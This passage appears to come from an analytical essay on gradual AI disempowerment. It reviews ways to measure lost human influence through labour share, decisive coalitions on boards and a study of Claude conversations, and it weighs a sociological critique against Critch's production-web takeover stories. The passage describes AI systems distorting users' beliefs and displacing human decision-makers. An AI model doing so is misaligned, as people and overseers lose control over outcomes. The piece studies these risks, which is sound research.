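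These proposals are closer to research problems than the 2021 stories were, because several of the quantities can be counted. However, they do not specify when failure has occurred. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment as the inability to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", but leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to judge whether an intervention works.

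#### Income and spending

The best data are on the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay. For American businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell again in the next quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60%, which they describe as stable for over a century, comes from a different series covering the whole economy.

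AI cannot explain most of this fall. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, long before companies could use today's AI systems. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* attributes the long decline to causes such as weaker trade unions and manufacturing jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent factor. A lower labour share also does not mean machines make more of the decisions, because the money may go to human shareholders.

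Consumer spending can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60 as wages and consumers spend 70. AI then replaces most workers, wages fall to 5, and the government makes up the difference. Consumers still spend 70, so an overseer who watched only spending would see no change, even though most of consumers' income now depends on a payment that politicians can cut, and few of them can strike.

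*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that people receive, and models how it would fall as AI did more of the work. The measure is clear, but the decline comes from the model's assumptions, not data. The measure also ignores dividends and government payments, so it could fall to zero while people still owned every company.

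#### Decisions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring who can decide. They focus on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. They would track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and whether their members are people or AI systems.

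A five-member company board shows how this might work. If the board decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, and there are ten possible groups of three. At first all ten consist of people. Four all-human groups remain after an AI system replaces one member, and one remains after a second replacement. After a third, the two remaining people can no longer decide anything by themselves, but the three AI systems can. The smallest decisive group has three members throughout, so an overseer would have to check who those members are to notice the change.

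Counting votes would still miss the loss of influence on a board of five people who always approve what an AI system recommends. Moon and Boudreaux recognise this problem and list control over which options reach human decision-makers as a separate way of losing influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of AI use can instead overstate disempowerment, because people who use AI to write all their code may have gained power over what matters to them. The post suggests sending overseers decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. The board members in the production web who cannot tell whom their companies serve would probably fail this test. A commenter on the post added that overseers may spot a problem and do nothing, for instance because they worry about liability.

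Other researchers have tried to define power more generally. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several definitions. One, called POWER, is the value a person could expect to achieve on average across many possible goals. It doesn't distinguish control from luck, so someone who received generous gifts whatever she did would score highly. Another, called empowerment, measures how strongly a person's actions can affect what happens next, but not whether she wants any of the possible results.

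#### Estimates from real conversations

The most detailed data concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, adopt moral judgments that are not their own or act against their values. Two of the paper's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

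The most common severe problem, a potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that users had adopted a distorted view, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048%. When the researchers also counted moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% for software development. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, so competition for customers may not remove the problem.

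These figures do not measure influence over an economy. A programmer whose conversations are all harmless may still lose her job to an AI system, and someone who follows bad advice about a relationship may still vote and earn as before. Another Claude model also rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a link to the larger problem, since teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflects human values.

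The available numbers for institutions are mostly assumptions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates governments that lose 8% of their capacity a year as they hand work to AI, with a further 9% loss from disuse. At 8% alone, capacity would halve in a little over eight years. The rates come from research on outsourcing, skill loss and organisational memory, and nobody has measured them in a government that relies on AI.

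None of this work estimates how much influence people have over a whole economy, and Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics existed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says this is difficult partly because humanity has no central authority or explicit goals to compare outcomes against.

The comparison with oil states suggests a narrower question that would meet the yardstick. Researchers could record what share of each government's revenue comes from people's work, and how often its policy changes when public opinion does. If policy stopped following opinion as the share fell, that would count as failure. Progress would be a voting rule or constitutional protection that kept policy following opinion even at low shares. Researchers could begin with existing oil states, without waiting for governments to depend on taxes from AI.

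### A sociological critique

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do about them. He discusses "Gradual Disempowerment" alongside Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of smaller AI harms that accumulate until society collapses, and credits both with considering society as well as technology. But he finds them technologically deterministic, because technology advances in them while people mostly look on. He also argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies often resist and correct harmful trends.

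His first mechanism is interpretation. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Expectations about AI can likewise change events before AI itself does, and can then lead to organised action. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters won rules on AI in their 2023 contract. Jedlička notes that the workers whom AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it, so the two sides could come into serious conflict.

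Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. The European Union has stronger worker protection and stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Early choices can also have lasting effects, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges in 1846. Drawing on psychology, he argues that some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it.

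He calls the possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's response to the expected arrival of very powerful AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development. It could come before any technical breakthrough and even prevent one.

Jedlička does not predict that resistance will succeed. He acknowledges that a failed revolt may strengthen those in power for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His argument shows that the smooth version is only one of many possible futures, but he gives no probabilities, including for how likely people are to avoid its ending. He also has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

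The best reply is in the 2025 paper itself, where Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the danger and stop it, and discuss how states, markets and cultures might correct one another. They answer that resistance works largely because the powerful need other people. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and an uprising is more likely to succeed if soldiers refuse to fire. AI could remove both kinds of leverage. By Jedlička's own account, the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, even though factories and farms still needed workers.

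Kulveit and colleagues also answer his point about different countries. A country that limits AI to protect human influence may fall behind economically, leaving the most powerful economies in countries where people have the least influence. Different laws would then delay the outcome without preventing it.

This reply works better against late resistance than early resistance. While companies and governments still need people, voters and workers can impose limits, and Jedlička's social singularity could occur then. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene now, so the main disagreement is about whether people will act before they lose their leverage, and whether any limits will survive competition from countries that reject them. People have often resisted new technologies, but none of those technologies could replace nearly everyone.

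### Do the objections apply to the production web?

Jedlička cites none of Critch's texts, but several of Jedlička's objections also apply to the production web stories. The psychological objection matters least, because a production web can form whether or not anyone feels attached to an AI system. Critch's version with strict and lax regulators partly addresses the objection about different countries, though it assumes the lax regulators win.

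All of Critch's versions end the same way, while some of Jedlička's paths lead to a society that stops or redirects AI. To rule out those paths, Critch would need evidence about how strong competitive pressure is.

The stories include some conflict, but the main resistance comes late and mostly from governments. Unions and protest movements play no part, perhaps because the retirement packages are so generous. Real companies might offer less, which would give workers a reason to organise while their employers still needed some of them.

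The objection about anticipation is the most serious one for the production web. Almost nobody in the stories expects the outcome early enough to organise against it, but real people have been able to read about it since 2021. If enough of them took such warnings seriously, they could demand limits on automated companies before a closed loop formed, and the stories would have served their purpose by helping to prevent the outcome they describe.
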